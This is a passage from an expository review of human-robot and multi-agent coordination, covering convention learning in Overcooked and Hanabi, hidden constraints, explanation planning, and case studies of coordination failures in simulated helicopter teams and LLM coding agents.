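An alternative is to prepare for many conventions and work out which one a new partner follows. Ni and colleagues trained ten partners for Overcooked, each with slightly different rewards so that they would develop different habits. They then measured how similar any two training pairs, A and B, were:

s(A, B) = (total score after swapping partners) / (total score with their own partners)

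A pair that always makes coffee and a pair that always makes juice would have a similarity of 0. The researchers grouped similar partners and trained a specialist to work with each group. During a game, their program predicts what the partner will try to do next, compares this prediction with those for each group, and switches to the specialist for the closest match.

In six of seven kitchens, this program matched or beat a single agent trained with all ten partners. It did so in all seven when the players could see only part of the kitchen. The ten new partners in the test were also simulated and had trained in much the same way as the originals. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), an agent also infers its partner's strategy and adapts in real time.

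This kind of inference relies on observing the partner's actions, so Ni and colleagues' program has to pick its first specialist at random. A poor start wastes a few seconds in Overcooked, but in a kitchen where nobody puts the mug back, it can determine which drink gets made before the robot has learned anything about its partner.

Much of the other work on unfamiliar partners uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players build five coloured stacks from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. They can see their partner's cards but not their own. Hints are scarce, so players give them extra meanings. Carroll and colleagues cite agents that learned to say "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play, a convention no newcomer would guess.

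*Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) presents BEACON, a program that learns from recorded Hanabi games. It sorts the recordings into groups that seem to follow different conventions, trains a specialist on each group, and then trains one agent to play well with all the specialists. That agent keeps practising in simulated continuations of games, where different specialists take over as its partner.

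Mirakhor compared BEACON with several older methods, including SAD and off-belief learning (OBL). SAD relies on self-play. OBL first trains an agent to take hints almost literally, without assuming that a partner's past actions carry any agreed meaning. The table gives average scores in two-player games.

| Method | With its training partner | Same method, separate training | Agents from other methods | Human beginners |
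| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.15 | 2.14 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 11.84 | not tested |
| OBL | 24.10 | 23.76 | 4.44 | 17.02 |
| BEACON | 24.21 | 24.18 | 13.47 | 17.48 |

The score in the first column barely predicts the scores in the other three. SAD plays very well with the partner it trained with but fails with an agent that differs only in the random numbers used in training. Of the methods compared, BEACON scored highest with agents trained by other methods, but it still got little more than half the available points. Its lead over the next-best method, TrajDiv (12.19), was within the reported spread. BEACON's clearer advantage is its shorter training, about 3 billion steps compared with TrajDiv's 27 billion.

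For the last column, Mirakhor recruited 30 members of a board game club who didn't know Hanabi. Each played three games with each of three AI partners, in random order. People did far better with BEACON than with SAD, but the difference between BEACON and OBL was not significant (p = .23).

OBL did badly with agents from other methods but well with people, probably because beginners have no Hanabi conventions and give literal hints, which suits a partner that reads them literally. Experienced players have their own conventions, so they could be harder partners for both programs. *The Convention Gap* (2026) notes that earlier research also found that scores between AI agents need not predict how well they cooperate with people. Tests with people are slow and expensive, so as a compromise, the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) scores Hanabi agents by pairing them with stand-ins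 built from human games.

### When a good score hides separate work

All these comparisons use the team's score, which can be high even if the partners barely cooperate. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) checked this in two Overcooked kitchens. In one, a wall separates the cooks, so they have to pass things across the counter. In the other, either cook can make soup alone by walking around the counter, but passing onions across it is faster.

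The researchers counted the times one cook's action made the other's possible, such as putting down an onion that the other picks up. They called these constructive if the onion ended up in a finished soup and the cooks hadn't just passed it back and forth. They recruited 36 students, five of them for a pilot, to play with four types of agent designed for unfamiliar partners.

Teams that cooperated more also scored more when cooperation was necessary (r = .81), but the link was weak when it was optional (r = .19). In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, teams with an agent called COLE averaged a respectable 76 points with fewer than two constructive exchanges per game. The four agents failed to take up 70 to 98 percent of the exchanges that people started in that kitchen, compared with 37 to 41 percent where cooperation was necessary.

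These percentages may overstate how often the agents failed to respond when a person invited an exchange, because the researchers counted any onion on the counter as the start of one. A person might have put an onion down just to free their hands. Working separately can also be fine if the soup still gets served. But the agents did no better with a scripted partner that followed the passing strategy throughout. The best agent averaged 0.83 constructive exchanges, while two cooks following the strategy together would have made 6.59.

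Passing onions and carrying them are two conventions for the same job. In the kitchen where cooperation is optional, a mismatch between them lowers the score only slightly, so it is hard to detect from the score. This objection to relying on scores is stronger for Overcooked than for Hanabi, where players can't see their own cards and need hints to score well. It wouldn't apply to the drink task, because neither partner can finish the drink alone. In early tests, Biswas and colleagues added a reward for constructive exchanges during training, and the agents then cooperated more but scored about the same.

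### From games to physical robots

None of these experiments used a physical robot, but a team in a real kitchen can face the same tie between two equally good plans. A robot that practises in simulation with a copy of itself can also pick up habits that other partners don't share. Hayler and colleagues cite a 2024 video of two Waymo cars failing to coordinate with each other as an example of deployed machines failing to break such a tie.

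The scores are a poorer guide to how well a robot would work with people. A robot can't practise with people for the billions of training steps that BEACON uses. The agents in these games also receive an exact record of every move, whereas a robot's camera system can misidentify what a person is doing. A collision between two cooks on a screen only wastes a moment, but a robot arm that keeps to its own route could hurt someone.

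In other ways the games are harder than real life. Most of them forbid talking, while a robot can ask "coffee or juice?" A robot that works with the same person every day also doesn't have to be ready for every stranger. It can develop a convention with that person, as people and robots did when they practised placing and drilling screws together.

However, asking the human settles the tie only if both drinks are still possible. If the human answers "juice" but the robot has just noticed that the only glass is cracked, juice is no longer possible, and the human may not know that.

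## Constraints that only one teammate knows

The crack in the glass is a contingent constraint, a restriction that arises from the particular situation and rules out plans that would normally work. Zhang and Williams consider cases where only some of the team know about the restriction. Even teammates who trained together and follow the same conventions may then count different plans as feasible.

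Suppose the glass is intact but stands on a shelf that the robot can't reach. The robot's constraints are now C1 and ¬glass, so its only feasible plan is coffee in the mug, while the human still thinks two plans are feasible. If the robot moves first, it fetches the mug, a human who knows C1 takes the coffee, and the task succeeds without the human learning about the shelf. But if the human has already taken the juice, the robot can no longer adapt. In Zhang and Williams's account, it can only explain the constraint and say that the task has failed.

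### Where these constraints come from

Some contingent constraints are physical limits of one teammate, such as a short arm or a worn motor that can't reach full speed. That teammate may know about a limit that nobody else can see. Such limits tend to stay the same when the task changes, so a partner who learns about one can use that knowledge in later tasks.

Other constraints come from changes in the surroundings. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) describes a rescue scenario in which a robot explores a damaged building while a commander outside works from a map drawn before the disaster. Rubble has blocked some of the routes on the map, and new routes may have opened. The robot learns of these changes first because it is inside the building.

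A teammate can also miss something that happens while they are out of the room or looking elsewhere. Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2022), in *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks*, give the example of a robot that puts sugar in a man's coffee while he isn't paying attention, then pushes the cup towards him. When he looks up, he can see that the cup has moved but not that it contains sugar. Favier and colleagues call the cup's position observable and the sugar inferrable, because he could have inferred its presence only by watching the robot add it.

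An event can also lift a constraint while a teammate is away. In the same paper's cooking example, the human may pour the pasta only after the robot has salted the water. If the robot adds the salt while the human is fetching the pasta from another room, the human returns thinking the restriction still applies and may wait unnecessarily.

### Not knowing, and believing there is no constraint

The human may be unsure whether the robot can reach the glass, or may be sure that it can. In the notation for beliefs about plans, an unsure human satisfies

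¬B_H sat(glass) ∧ ¬B_H ¬sat(glass)

and a human who is sure satisfies

B_H sat(glass)

Zhang and Williams represent the difference by having each agent rank the situations it considers possible by plausibility. An agent believes whatever holds in all of its top-ranked situations. An unsure human ranks "the robot can reach it" and "the robot can't reach it" equally, and so believes neither. A human who is sure ranks "can" above "can't", but may still consider "can't" possible and switch to it on hearing about the shelf.

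A human who is unsure about the robot's reach has a reason to ask, to wait and see what the robot brings, or to take coffee to be safe. A human who is sure, or who has never thought about it, has no such reason, so the robot has to raise the matter itself. The same is true when only the human knows the constraint. Programmers can make a robot ask about anything it has marked as uncertain, but it will not ask about a constraint that is missing from its plan library.

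### Why watching may not reveal a constraint

A teammate could try to discover a hidden limit by observation, but Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* that a demonstration shows what a robot did, not what it could have done. If the robot never fetches the glass, it may be unable to, or nobody may have wanted juice.

How much the human can learn from the robot's choices depends on how often the glass would have been useful. Suppose the human puts the chance that the robot can't reach the glass at 10 percent, then sees it fetch the mug five mornings in a row. A robot that could reach both and chose at random would do this one time in 32, so the chance that it can't reach the glass rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/32), or about 78 percent. But if the household wants coffee, and therefore the mug, on 95 percent of mornings, a robot that could reach both would fetch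 the mug five times running about 77 percent of the time, and the estimate would rise only from 10 percent to 13.

A helpful partner can make a limit harder to notice. When two people carry a table and one can't lift very high, the other can lower their end to keep the table level. Someone watching the table sees nothing unusual, and the weaker person's movements may look normal too. The best evidence of the limit may be how the stronger person compensates for it.

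### Inferring a limit from both partners' actions

Ye and colleagues, at the Honda Research Institute USA and Johns Hopkins University, built a simulated test around this idea. A helper robot first watches a demonstrator and a partner carry an object together across open space. The partner has a physical limit that nobody tells the helper about. The helper then takes the demonstrator's place and must carry the object with the same partner around obstacles, which may require movements it has never seen the pair make.

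There are three settings:

- **Rod.** Two agents push on the ends of a rod in a flat, two-dimensional world. The partner can push only within a certain range of directions, and there are 2,665 candidate ranges.
- **Fixed arms.** Two robot arms hold the ends of a beam. Each of the partner's six joints may have a lower top speed, or a tighter upper or lower limit on its position, which makes 18 possible restrictions. The partner has at most two of them, so there are 1 + 18 + 153 = 172 candidates, including no restriction at all.
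- **Mobile arms.** The arms stand on bases that can move. Combining 25 possibilities for the base with 19 for the arm gives 475 candidates.

For each candidate limit c, the helper's program works out how likely the two robots' actions would be if c were true:

L(c) = log p(c) + Σ log ρ_c(a_D, a_P)

Here p(c) is the probability of c before the helper has watched any demonstrations. The demonstrator's action at a given moment is a_D, the partner's is a_P, and ρ_c is the probability of that pair of actions under c. The sum runs over every moment of every demonstration. The program assumes that each robot usually picks good actions, given what it expects from the other. A limit therefore changes the prediction in two ways, by removing some of the partner's options and by changing the demonstrator's best response. In the two settings with arms, exact calculation takes too long, so a trained neural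 network estimates the scores.

Watching both robots helped most when the partner's behaviour revealed little. With fixed arms, it roughly halved the error in the inferred limit compared with watching the partner alone. With the rod, it helped with only one or two demonstrations, but after four the partner's actions alone were enough.

The table shows how often the pair reached the goal in tasks with obstacles. The methods that learn from demonstrations had eight to learn from.

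| What the helper's planner used | Rod | Fixed arms | Mobile arms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No information from demonstrations | 51.9% | 0% | 25.9% |
| Limit inferred by an older method | 55.6% | 44.4% | 37.0% |
| Limit inferred by Ye and colleagues' method | 92.6% | 85.2% | 63.0% |
| The true limit (the "oracle") | 96.3% | 88.9% | 70.4% |

Each percentage comes from 27 trials, so the new method succeeded in only one or two fewer trials than the oracle in each setting. A robot trained to copy the demonstrator failed in every trial with obstacles, though it had sometimes succeeded in open space. In the new task, a robot benefited from knowing the partner's limit but not from copying the demonstrator's movements. The oracle's failures with mobile arms must have other causes, such as the planner's short search time.

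These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Ye and colleagues generated the demonstrations with the same model of behaviour that the program uses to interpret them. They also gave the program a complete list of candidate limits and the goal of each demonstration. The tests covered only three limits per setting. All the partners were simulated robots, and Ye and colleagues leave work with humans to future research. A person carrying a sofa may favour one arm out of habit, and the program could mistake this for a limit.

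### Telling a teammate who was away

The robot can avoid much of this guesswork by saying what it knows, provided it can tell what its teammate has missed. Favier and colleagues' planner estimates the human's beliefs at every point in a plan. In the cooking example, when the human returns to the kitchen, the planner updates its estimate with everything the human can now see. It then checks whether any remaining false beliefs could change what the human does or what those actions achieve. If so, it searches for the smallest set of facts that would prevent this, and the robot tells the human those facts. Here the robot mentions the salt but not the stove, because the human can see that the stove is on.

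Favier and colleagues compared this planner with an earlier one that assumed everybody notices every action. They used two tasks, cooking pasta and packing boxes, with 512 starting situations each. In 87.5 percent of these, the human and the robot began with different beliefs. The earlier planner produced a workable plan 21.8 percent of the time, and the new one always did. About a fifth of the earlier planner's failures were deadlocks, such as a human waiting for salt that was already in the pot.

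About 62 percent of the new planner's plans included a message. So at least a quarter of all its plans began with a mismatch that the robot never had to mention, because the human could see the true situation or because the mismatch made no difference. No people took part in the tests, and the perfect success rate depends heavily on the robot always knowing the true situation and the human believing whatever it says.

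The 2022 planner treats the human as certain of their beliefs, right or wrong. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024) allows for a human who knows that they have missed something. In its example, a human and a robot sort coloured cubes into two boxes. Cubes from the main table must go in one box and cubes from a second table in the other, but it doesn't matter which table gets which box.

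The human goes to the second table to pick up a white cube. Meanwhile the robot puts a red cube from the main table into box 1, which means that the white cube can now go only in box 2. If the boxes are transparent, the human sees this on returning. If they are opaque, the human has to reason about what the robot may have done:

1. While the human walks over, the robot may have picked up the red cube or done nothing, which makes two possibilities.
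2. While the human picks up the white cube, the robot may have acted again. The red cube could now be on the table, in the robot's hand, in box 1 or in box 2.
3. Back at the main table, the human sees that the cube is neither on the table nor in the robot's hand. That leaves the two boxes.

The planner assumes that the human acts only if the action is allowed in every remaining possibility, so the human doesn't put the white cube anywhere yet. The robot can tell them that box 2 is empty, or wait for them to ask.

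When there is also a yellow cube on the main table, the robot can instead hold on to it until the human returns, then put it in box 1 in front of them. The human knows that cubes from the main table go together, so they can work out where the red one is. Waiting delays the task but makes a message unnecessary. Shekhar and colleagues note that finishing the job while the human is away and explaining afterwards isn't always preferable.

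Planning of this kind takes a lot of computing, mainly because every action the human might imagine multiplies the possibilities the planner has to track. The planner took 9 seconds for two cubes with transparent boxes and 14 seconds with opaque ones. With three cubes, opaque boxes and up to four robot actions while the human was away, it took about three and a half hours. It does this work before the task starts, but Shekhar and colleagues still recommend it only for short face-to-face tasks. They report the planner's output and running times but have not yet published a user study.

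### Asking only when the answer matters

Sometimes the human knows the constraint and the robot doesn't. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, study a drone that has to deliver medicine to an injured person. Its cameras detect objects that may block the way, such as smoke, a net and a fire, and a human operator can tell it which ones it can pass.

The drone's program first finds the best route for each combination of answers. It ignores any object that affects none of these routes. In one example, it never asks about a yellow box because no candidate route goes near it. It then chooses the questions with the lowest expected cost:

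V(s) = min over U of [λ₁ + |U| λ₂ + expected V after the answer]

The state s records the drone's information so far, and U is the set of objects it asks about in one question. Interrupting the human carries a penalty of λ₁, and each object in the question adds λ₂. Once only one route is consistent with the answers, V is zero and the drone stops asking.

Fang and colleagues set λ₁ to 10 and λ₂ to 1. Asking about two objects together then carries a penalty of 12. Asking separately carries a penalty of 11, plus another 11 if the second question is needed. The drone should therefore combine the questions whenever the chance of needing the second answer is above 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. If the penalty for interrupting were lower, it would ask one thing at a time more often. The researchers chose these values and did not measure how much people mind being interrupted.

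In simulation, they compared this program with one that never asked questions and one that asked about every uncertainty. They ran each of 20 simple and 5 complex scenarios five times. The program that never asked succeeded 71 percent of the time in the simple scenarios and 40 percent in the complex ones. Both programs that asked questions always succeeded, but the selective one asked 56.8 percent fewer questions.

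They also flew a real drone, with three different spoken commands.

| Real drone | Success | Questions per command |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never asks | 33.3% | 0 |
| Asks about everything | 100% | 2.7 |
| Asks selectively | 100% | 1.3 |

The success rates are based on one flight per command. They are also weak evidence about hidden constraints, because the drone that never asked questions failed mainly when the command didn't specify which box held the medicine, and it went to the nearest box, which was the wrong one. The reduction in questions is more relevant, since both of the other programs asked about the medicine but only one asked about obstacles that made no difference.

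This method depends on the drone detecting its own uncertainty. If its cameras show a route as clear when it isn't, the program won't generate a question. The operator may know about the obstruction but not realise that the drone hasn't detected it.

### A maze with two sets of walls

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Agent Coordination in Games under Incomplete Information via Multi-Step Intent*, tested people in a game where each partner always has constraints that the other can't see. In Gnomes at Night, two players take turns moving one token through a maze. The players have different walls, and each sees only their own and can move the token only where those walls allow. In this version, both players see the goal. A blocked player can hand over control and hope that the partner has a way through.

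The players don't tell each other where their walls are. Each marks a path of cells they would like the partner to follow next. A human might mark three cells beyond a wall, for example, to ask the software partner to carry the token past it.

The software estimates the human's walls from the human's moves. It starts by giving every possible move a 50 percent chance of being open. When the human makes a move, the estimate for that move rises sharply, because the way must be open. The estimates for the other moves from that cell fall only slightly, since the human may never have tried them. The same ambiguity arises with a robot that never fetches the glass. In one recorded game, the software worked out the edges of one room after 100 steps and needed about 620 steps to infer the overall layout.

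Eighteen university students each played three games with each of three software partners, which makes 54 games per partner.

| How the partner used the human's marks | Games won |
| --- | --- |
| Ignored them and took the shortest route it could find | 38.89% |
| Used the next marked cell to break ties | 51.85% |
| Gave a bonus to every cell on the marked path | 57.41% |

Chen and colleagues describe the partner that used the whole path as 18.52 and 5.56 percent better than the others. These are percentage-point differences, equal to ten and three games out of 54. The paper gives no significance tests. If we treat the games as independent, the ten-game difference is borderline (p of about .05) and the three-game difference could easily be chance. Students also rated the whole-path partner as less frustrating and less demanding to work with.

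All three partners estimated the human's walls in the same way, so the study can't show whether those estimates helped. It suggests that a partner does better when it considers where the human wants it to go, even if the human never explains why.

When the token was shut in on their side, some students marked the cells around the closed room to signal that they were trapped. The software could treat marks only as places to go, so it couldn't interpret these as a report about walls. Other students got frustrated when the partner seemed to ignore the path they had marked. Chen and colleagues suggest adding natural language. The attempts to signal being trapped suggest that people sometimes want to state a constraint as well as make a request.

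### The smallest useful explanation

If the robot does explain a constraint, it has to decide how much to say. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues proposed an answer in 2017, in the paper that gave the 2018 rescue study its title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. When the robot's best plan looks wasteful or impossible by the human's model, the robot looks for the fewest corrections to that model that would make the plan look best there too:

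C(π\*, M̂) = C\*(M̂)

Here π\* is the robot's plan and M̂ is the human's model after the corrections. C(π\*, M̂) is the cost of the plan in that model, and C\*(M̂) is the lowest cost of any plan the model allows. A computer can find the explanation by trying single corrections, then pairs, and so on, until the two costs are equal.

One example is Fetch, a wheeled robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it drives, or it may topple over. A human who doesn't know this sees it pick up a block, tuck in its arm and drive off, and thinks the tuck was unnecessary. The human's model omits three facts: driving requires a tucked arm, driving requires a lowered body, and tucking the arm also lowers the body. The robot needs to mention only the first to make its plan look sensible.

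An explanation this short can fail later if the human learns that driving also requires a lowered body, but not that tucking the arm lowers it. The plan will then seem to lack a step. Chakraborti and colleagues also define a longer kind of explanation that stays valid whatever else the human learns about the robot's model. For Fetch, it consists of two facts: driving requires a lowered body, and tucking the arm lowers it.

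The robot can sometimes leave out most of the differences between the two models. In a standard block-stacking problem with ten differences, it had to mention only two or three, but in a delivery problem with five, it had to mention four or all five. The search also slows as the number of differences grows, and with ten it took between 48 seconds and almost two hours. The robot also needs to know the human's model in the first place, which the 2017 paper assumes it does.

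*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) examined whether people explain plans in this way. Twenty-two people played the robot in the damaged building. For each of 12 plans, they marked up a teammate's outdated map to convince the teammate that the route was correct and as short as possible. Most participants with no other instructions marked every difference between the maps. Those who were also asked to use as little information as possible mostly gave the minimal explanation. People can therefore produce minimal explanations, but don't seem to prefer them when the maps are small and there is no hurry. Many participants also added written notes, so correcting the map may not have felt like enough.

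Several explanations can also have the same minimal length. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value some more than others, so the number of corrections alone does not determine which one the robot should give.

Zhang and Williams's more basic objection is that most of this work treats the human as an observer. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) still describes the problem as a "human observer" finding the robot's plan inexplicable. This suits the commander outside the building, who mainly needs to understand what the robot is doing. Correcting the human's model to match the robot's also makes sense there, because the robot can see the rubble. When only the human knows about the obstruction, the robot's model is the one that needs correcting. The 2017 paper mentions that further dialogue could update the robot's model,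 but does not develop the idea.

A human who shares the work also has to choose an action, and may choose wrongly even when the robot's plan makes sense to them. Suppose the human thinks any cup will do, and the robot plans to put coffee in the mug. In the human's model, this plan is as good as any other, so the smallest explanation is to say nothing. But the human may still take the juice. To prevent this, the robot has to consider what the human will do next, as Zhang and Williams's program does when it decides whether to explain a constraint.

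## How coordination fails when plans are wrongly assumed to be shared

A robot that assumes the human has the same feasible plans as it does has no reason to explain, ask or wait. The team will often succeed anyway, by chance. For example, if the robot fetches the mug and a human who doesn't know C1 picks a drink at random, they still end up with coffee half the time. How the team fails depends on which belief is missing and who lacks it.

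| Failure | Pattern of belief | Who notices at once | Can they undo it? | What would have prevented it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incompatible choices | The robot wrongly thinks the human knows C1 | The robot | Only by putting something back | The human knowing C1, or the robot knowing that the human doesn't |
| Misread intent | The human mistakes a limit of the robot's for a choice | Nobody | Yes, until someone relies on it | The human knowing about the limit |
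| Both wait | Each thinks the other will go first | Nobody | Yes, until a deadline passes | Either partner knowing that the other is waiting |
| Carrying on in vain | Only the robot knows that no feasible plan remains | The robot | No, but the robot can stop further waste by speaking up | The human knowing that the task has failed |
| Work done twice or not at all | One partner is wrong about what the other has done | Usually nobody | Depends on the step | A correct belief about which steps are done |

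### Choices that don't go together

The most direct failure takes three steps:

1. The robot knows C1 and assumes the human does too. It fetches the mug and expects coffee.
2. The human thinks any cup will do, and takes the juice.
3. No feasible plan remains. The robot can deduce this immediately, but the human sees nothing wrong, because juice in a mug is on the human's list.

The robot wrongly believes that the human thinks the mug and juice conditions cannot be satisfied together (B_H ¬sat(mug ∧ juice)), when the human thinks they can (B_H sat(mug ∧ juice)). If the robot had known this, it could have let the human go first and adapted.

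*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) documents coordination failures in teams of AI coding agents. Two agents built on language models each had to add a different new feature to the same program. Each agent worked on its own copy and saw only its own instructions, but they could message each other. A script then merged their changes and ran tests for both features.

In one task, the agents had to extend a function that groups items, such as users by city. The first agent added a setting that controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as different cities, which had to be off by default. The second added an option to list the groups in reverse order. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would edit. In one message, the second agent described the first agent's setting as on by default. Neither agent noticed the discrepancy, and the team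 failed the task. They had agreed on who would edit what without checking that they meant to build the same thing, much as a robot and a human might agree on who fetches the container without mentioning C1.

### A limit mistaken for a choice

A misread intent can go unnoticed for longer, because the first drink may turn out fine. This could happen in the earlier example of the glass on the high shelf, if the human knows C1 but doesn't know that the robot can't reach the glass.

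1. On Monday the robot fetches the mug, the only container it can reach. The human takes this as a choice of coffee and brews some.
2. On Tuesday the human wants juice and takes it first, expecting the robot to bring the glass.
3. The robot can't, and no feasible plan remains.

The robot could have prevented this at any time before the human took the juice, but only if it knew that the human was still counting on the glass. It could not have learned this from Monday's success.

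*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) describes a similar misreading between two drivers, adapted from Cohen and Levesque. Bob doesn't know the way home from a party, and a third person tells Alice that Bob will follow her car. Bob isn't sure she agreed. When she turns down one side street after another, he may decide she is lost and stop following, leaving her to circle back and look for him. If Bob takes a wrong turn, Alice may conclude that he now knows his way and drive off. Each action fits more than one intention, and the drivers never agreed directly with each other on what they were doing together.

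Klein and colleagues think people who work together enter into a "Basic Compact", usually without saying so. It commits them to look for and repair any loss of common ground, the mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the work depends on. By that standard, the robot should have mentioned the shelf on Monday, even though the coffee was fine.

### Each waiting for the other

Partners who both know C1 can still get stuck if the robot is instructed to let the human choose and the human is used to a robot that always fetches the container first. Each expects the other to move, so both wait.

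The robot can learn something from the human's inaction. Suppose the robot is 90 percent sure that the human means to go first, and a human who means to go first has an 80 percent chance of doing so in any ten-second period. After ten seconds without a move, the robot's estimate should fall to 0.18 / 0.28, or about 64 percent. After twenty seconds it should be about 26 percent, and the robot would do better to fetch something. But the human may lose patience at the same moment, and the two could then reach for a mug and a carton of juice together.

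Zhang and Williams say that execution "hangs" when it has neither succeeded nor failed and nobody plans to act. One cause they list is a robot's false belief that its partner will act. They suggest letting the robot take its next best action after a long wait.

Teams of simulated helicopters had trouble with waiting in 1995 and 1996. A separate program flew each helicopter, following coordination rules that its programmers had written by hand for the situations they foresaw. A company of up to eight would fly to a holding point and wait there while one or two scouts flew ahead to look over the battle position. Tambe, in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997), lists nine breakdowns from these exercises. In four of them somebody waited indefinitely:

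- The only scout crashed into a hillside, and the company kept waiting for its report.
- The orders failed to make anyone the scout, so the company waited for a report that nobody was going to send.
- A scout was the only helicopter to reach the holding area. It scouted the position anyway, then waited for the rest of the company to move forward.
- Two companies were using the same radio channels by accident. Interference wiped out one commander's first message, and that company hung.

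A helicopter waiting for a scout cannot tell whether the scout has crashed or is just slow, so it keeps waiting until it gets some news or reaches a time limit. The hand-written rules covered only what to do when the scout's report arrived.

### Carrying on when no plan remains

When the human has taken the juice and the robot can't reach the glass, only the robot knows that no feasible plan remains. If it stops without saying why, the human will keep waiting for the glass. If it explains the problem, they still can't make the drink, but the human won't waste time waiting.

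In one such breakdown described by Tambe, a company commander broke off an engagement with the enemy and flew home alone, leaving the rest of the company at the battle position. Tambe points out that a commander with a joint commitment, in Cohen and Levesque's sense, would have told the others before leaving.

In another breakdown, every helicopter had run out of ammunition, but the company failed to infer that its mission couldn't continue. If each program knew about just its own ammunition, the company had only distributed knowledge that the mission was over, meaning that the members' combined information implied it but no single member knew it. A duty to announce private discoveries would not have been enough, since nobody had discovered that the mission was impossible. Each program also needed a reason to report its own supply.

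### Work done twice, or not at all

Zhang and Williams assume that both partners see every action, which rules out the last kind of failure. It can occur when one partner misses an action. Suppose the coffee machine needs water and either partner can fill the tank. If the human fills it while the robot is in the pantry, the robot may return believing the tank is still empty, pour in a second jug and flood the counter.

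The opposite mistake is harder to catch. The robot hears the tap running and thinks the human is filling the tank, but the human is washing their hands. The human thinks the robot filled it earlier, as it usually does. A robot that thinks the tank is empty will probably look at it before pouring, but nobody checks a tank they think is full, so the pair finds out only when the machine runs dry.

Both mistakes occur in practice. One helicopter destroyed an enemy vehicle and didn't tell the others, which led to an unnecessary detour to avoid it. In a CooperBench task, two agents agreed that one agent's code would correct a photograph's orientation before the other's code cropped it. Both said they expected no conflicts, and their changes merged cleanly, but the merged program contained no orientation step. In another task, an agent warned its partner not to add a piece of text-matching code,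 because it was adding that code itself. The partner added it anyway, with an error, and the merged program kept the faulty version.

### How often language-model teams fail

Khatua and colleagues built 652 of these two-feature tasks from 12 open-source software libraries and tested five language models from 2025. GPT-5 succeeded on 315 tasks (48 percent) when a single agent added both features, but on only 183 (28 percent) when two agents shared the work. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 307 and 168.

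The researchers reviewed 50 of the teams' failed attempts by hand, reading the conversations alongside the merged code, and assigned each failure to one of three causes.

| Cause | What happened | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expectation | An agent said what it was doing, but its partner carried on as if it weren't | 42% |
| Commitment | An agent didn't do what it had promised | 32% |
| Communication | An agent left out information or didn't answer a question | 26% |

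These shares are rough because they come from 50 cases. The 95 percent interval for expectation runs from about 29 to 56 percent, and the interval for communication from about 16 to 40 percent, so a larger sample could change the order. Khatua and colleagues used a language model to label the visible symptoms of failure, and human experts agreed with its labels in 48 of 50 cases. They report no similar check on the causes, which take more interpretation.

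The first two causes together make up 74 percent of the sample. *AECP* (2026), which proposes a communication protocol for coding agents, points out that in both, the agents had communicated but then acted in ways that didn't fit what they had said. Klein and colleagues describe a ladder of steps for the recipient of a message, who has to notice it, take in its contents, understand it and act on it. Most of these failures seem to occur at the later steps.

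Switching off the messages made no significant difference to success. GPT-5 pairs succeeded about 28 percent of the time with or without them. Messages did help the agents avoid conflicting edits. Pairs ran into merge conflicts 29.4 percent of the time when an agent stated a plan in its first message, and 51.5 percent of the time otherwise. But agents that edit different lines can still write code that doesn't work together.

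These problems also arise in teams that don't have to organise themselves. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) examined seven popular frameworks for running teams of language models, on more than 200 tasks. Many such frameworks assign roles and an order of work in advance. Six expert annotators helped to sort the failures into 14 types, including a family of types that involve misalignment between agents. The experts applied the labels consistently (a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This is good evidence that observers can recognise such failures, but it doesn't establish what caused them.

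Both studies used models that are now old. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), GPT-6 Astra agents coordinated through a shared store of notes in all 50 valid runs. GPT-5.4 mini agents did so in 26 of 49, and one of Google's Pro models never did. The models differed mainly in whether they wrote anything to the store, and less in whether they read it. So some recent models tell their partners what they need to know without being asked, but a higher-tier model isn't always better at this.

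We can't infer much about robots in kitchens from the percentages. A coding agent can't see its partner's copy of the program, so it has to trust its partner's promises. A human in a kitchen can look up and check whether the robot has fetched the mug. The coding agents are isolated more like a robot in another room. Mistakes in software are also easier to fix than a spilt drink. But the gap between telling and acting should carry over. A robot that says "I can't reach the glass" still has to watch whether the human puts the juice back, and a human working with a robot built on a language model should check that it does what it said.

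### Is missing common knowledge to blame?

In all five failures in the drink task, the partners lack common knowledge of something that matters. This doesn't show that the lack caused the failures, since partners without common knowledge often succeed. In each trace, the partners would have succeeded without common knowledge if one of them had held one additional belief. A more useful test is to add that belief, change nothing else, and ask whether the failure would still have happened.

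Three of Tambe's nine breakdowns pass this test fairly clearly. In the first, the commander knew the engagement was over, and in the second, the gunner knew the vehicle was gone, but their teammates didn't. In the third, one pilot processed its orders before the rest and flew off towards the battle position without them. It would presumably have waited if it had known they weren't ready.

Missing mutual knowledge or an unreliable channel could explain two more breakdowns equally well. In one, radio interference wiped out a message. In the other, a commander's instructions got lost because the pilots were busy with other tasks. The remedy Tambe describes covers both explanations, because a member who proposes a joint action has to ask for confirmation and try again if the message doesn't get through.

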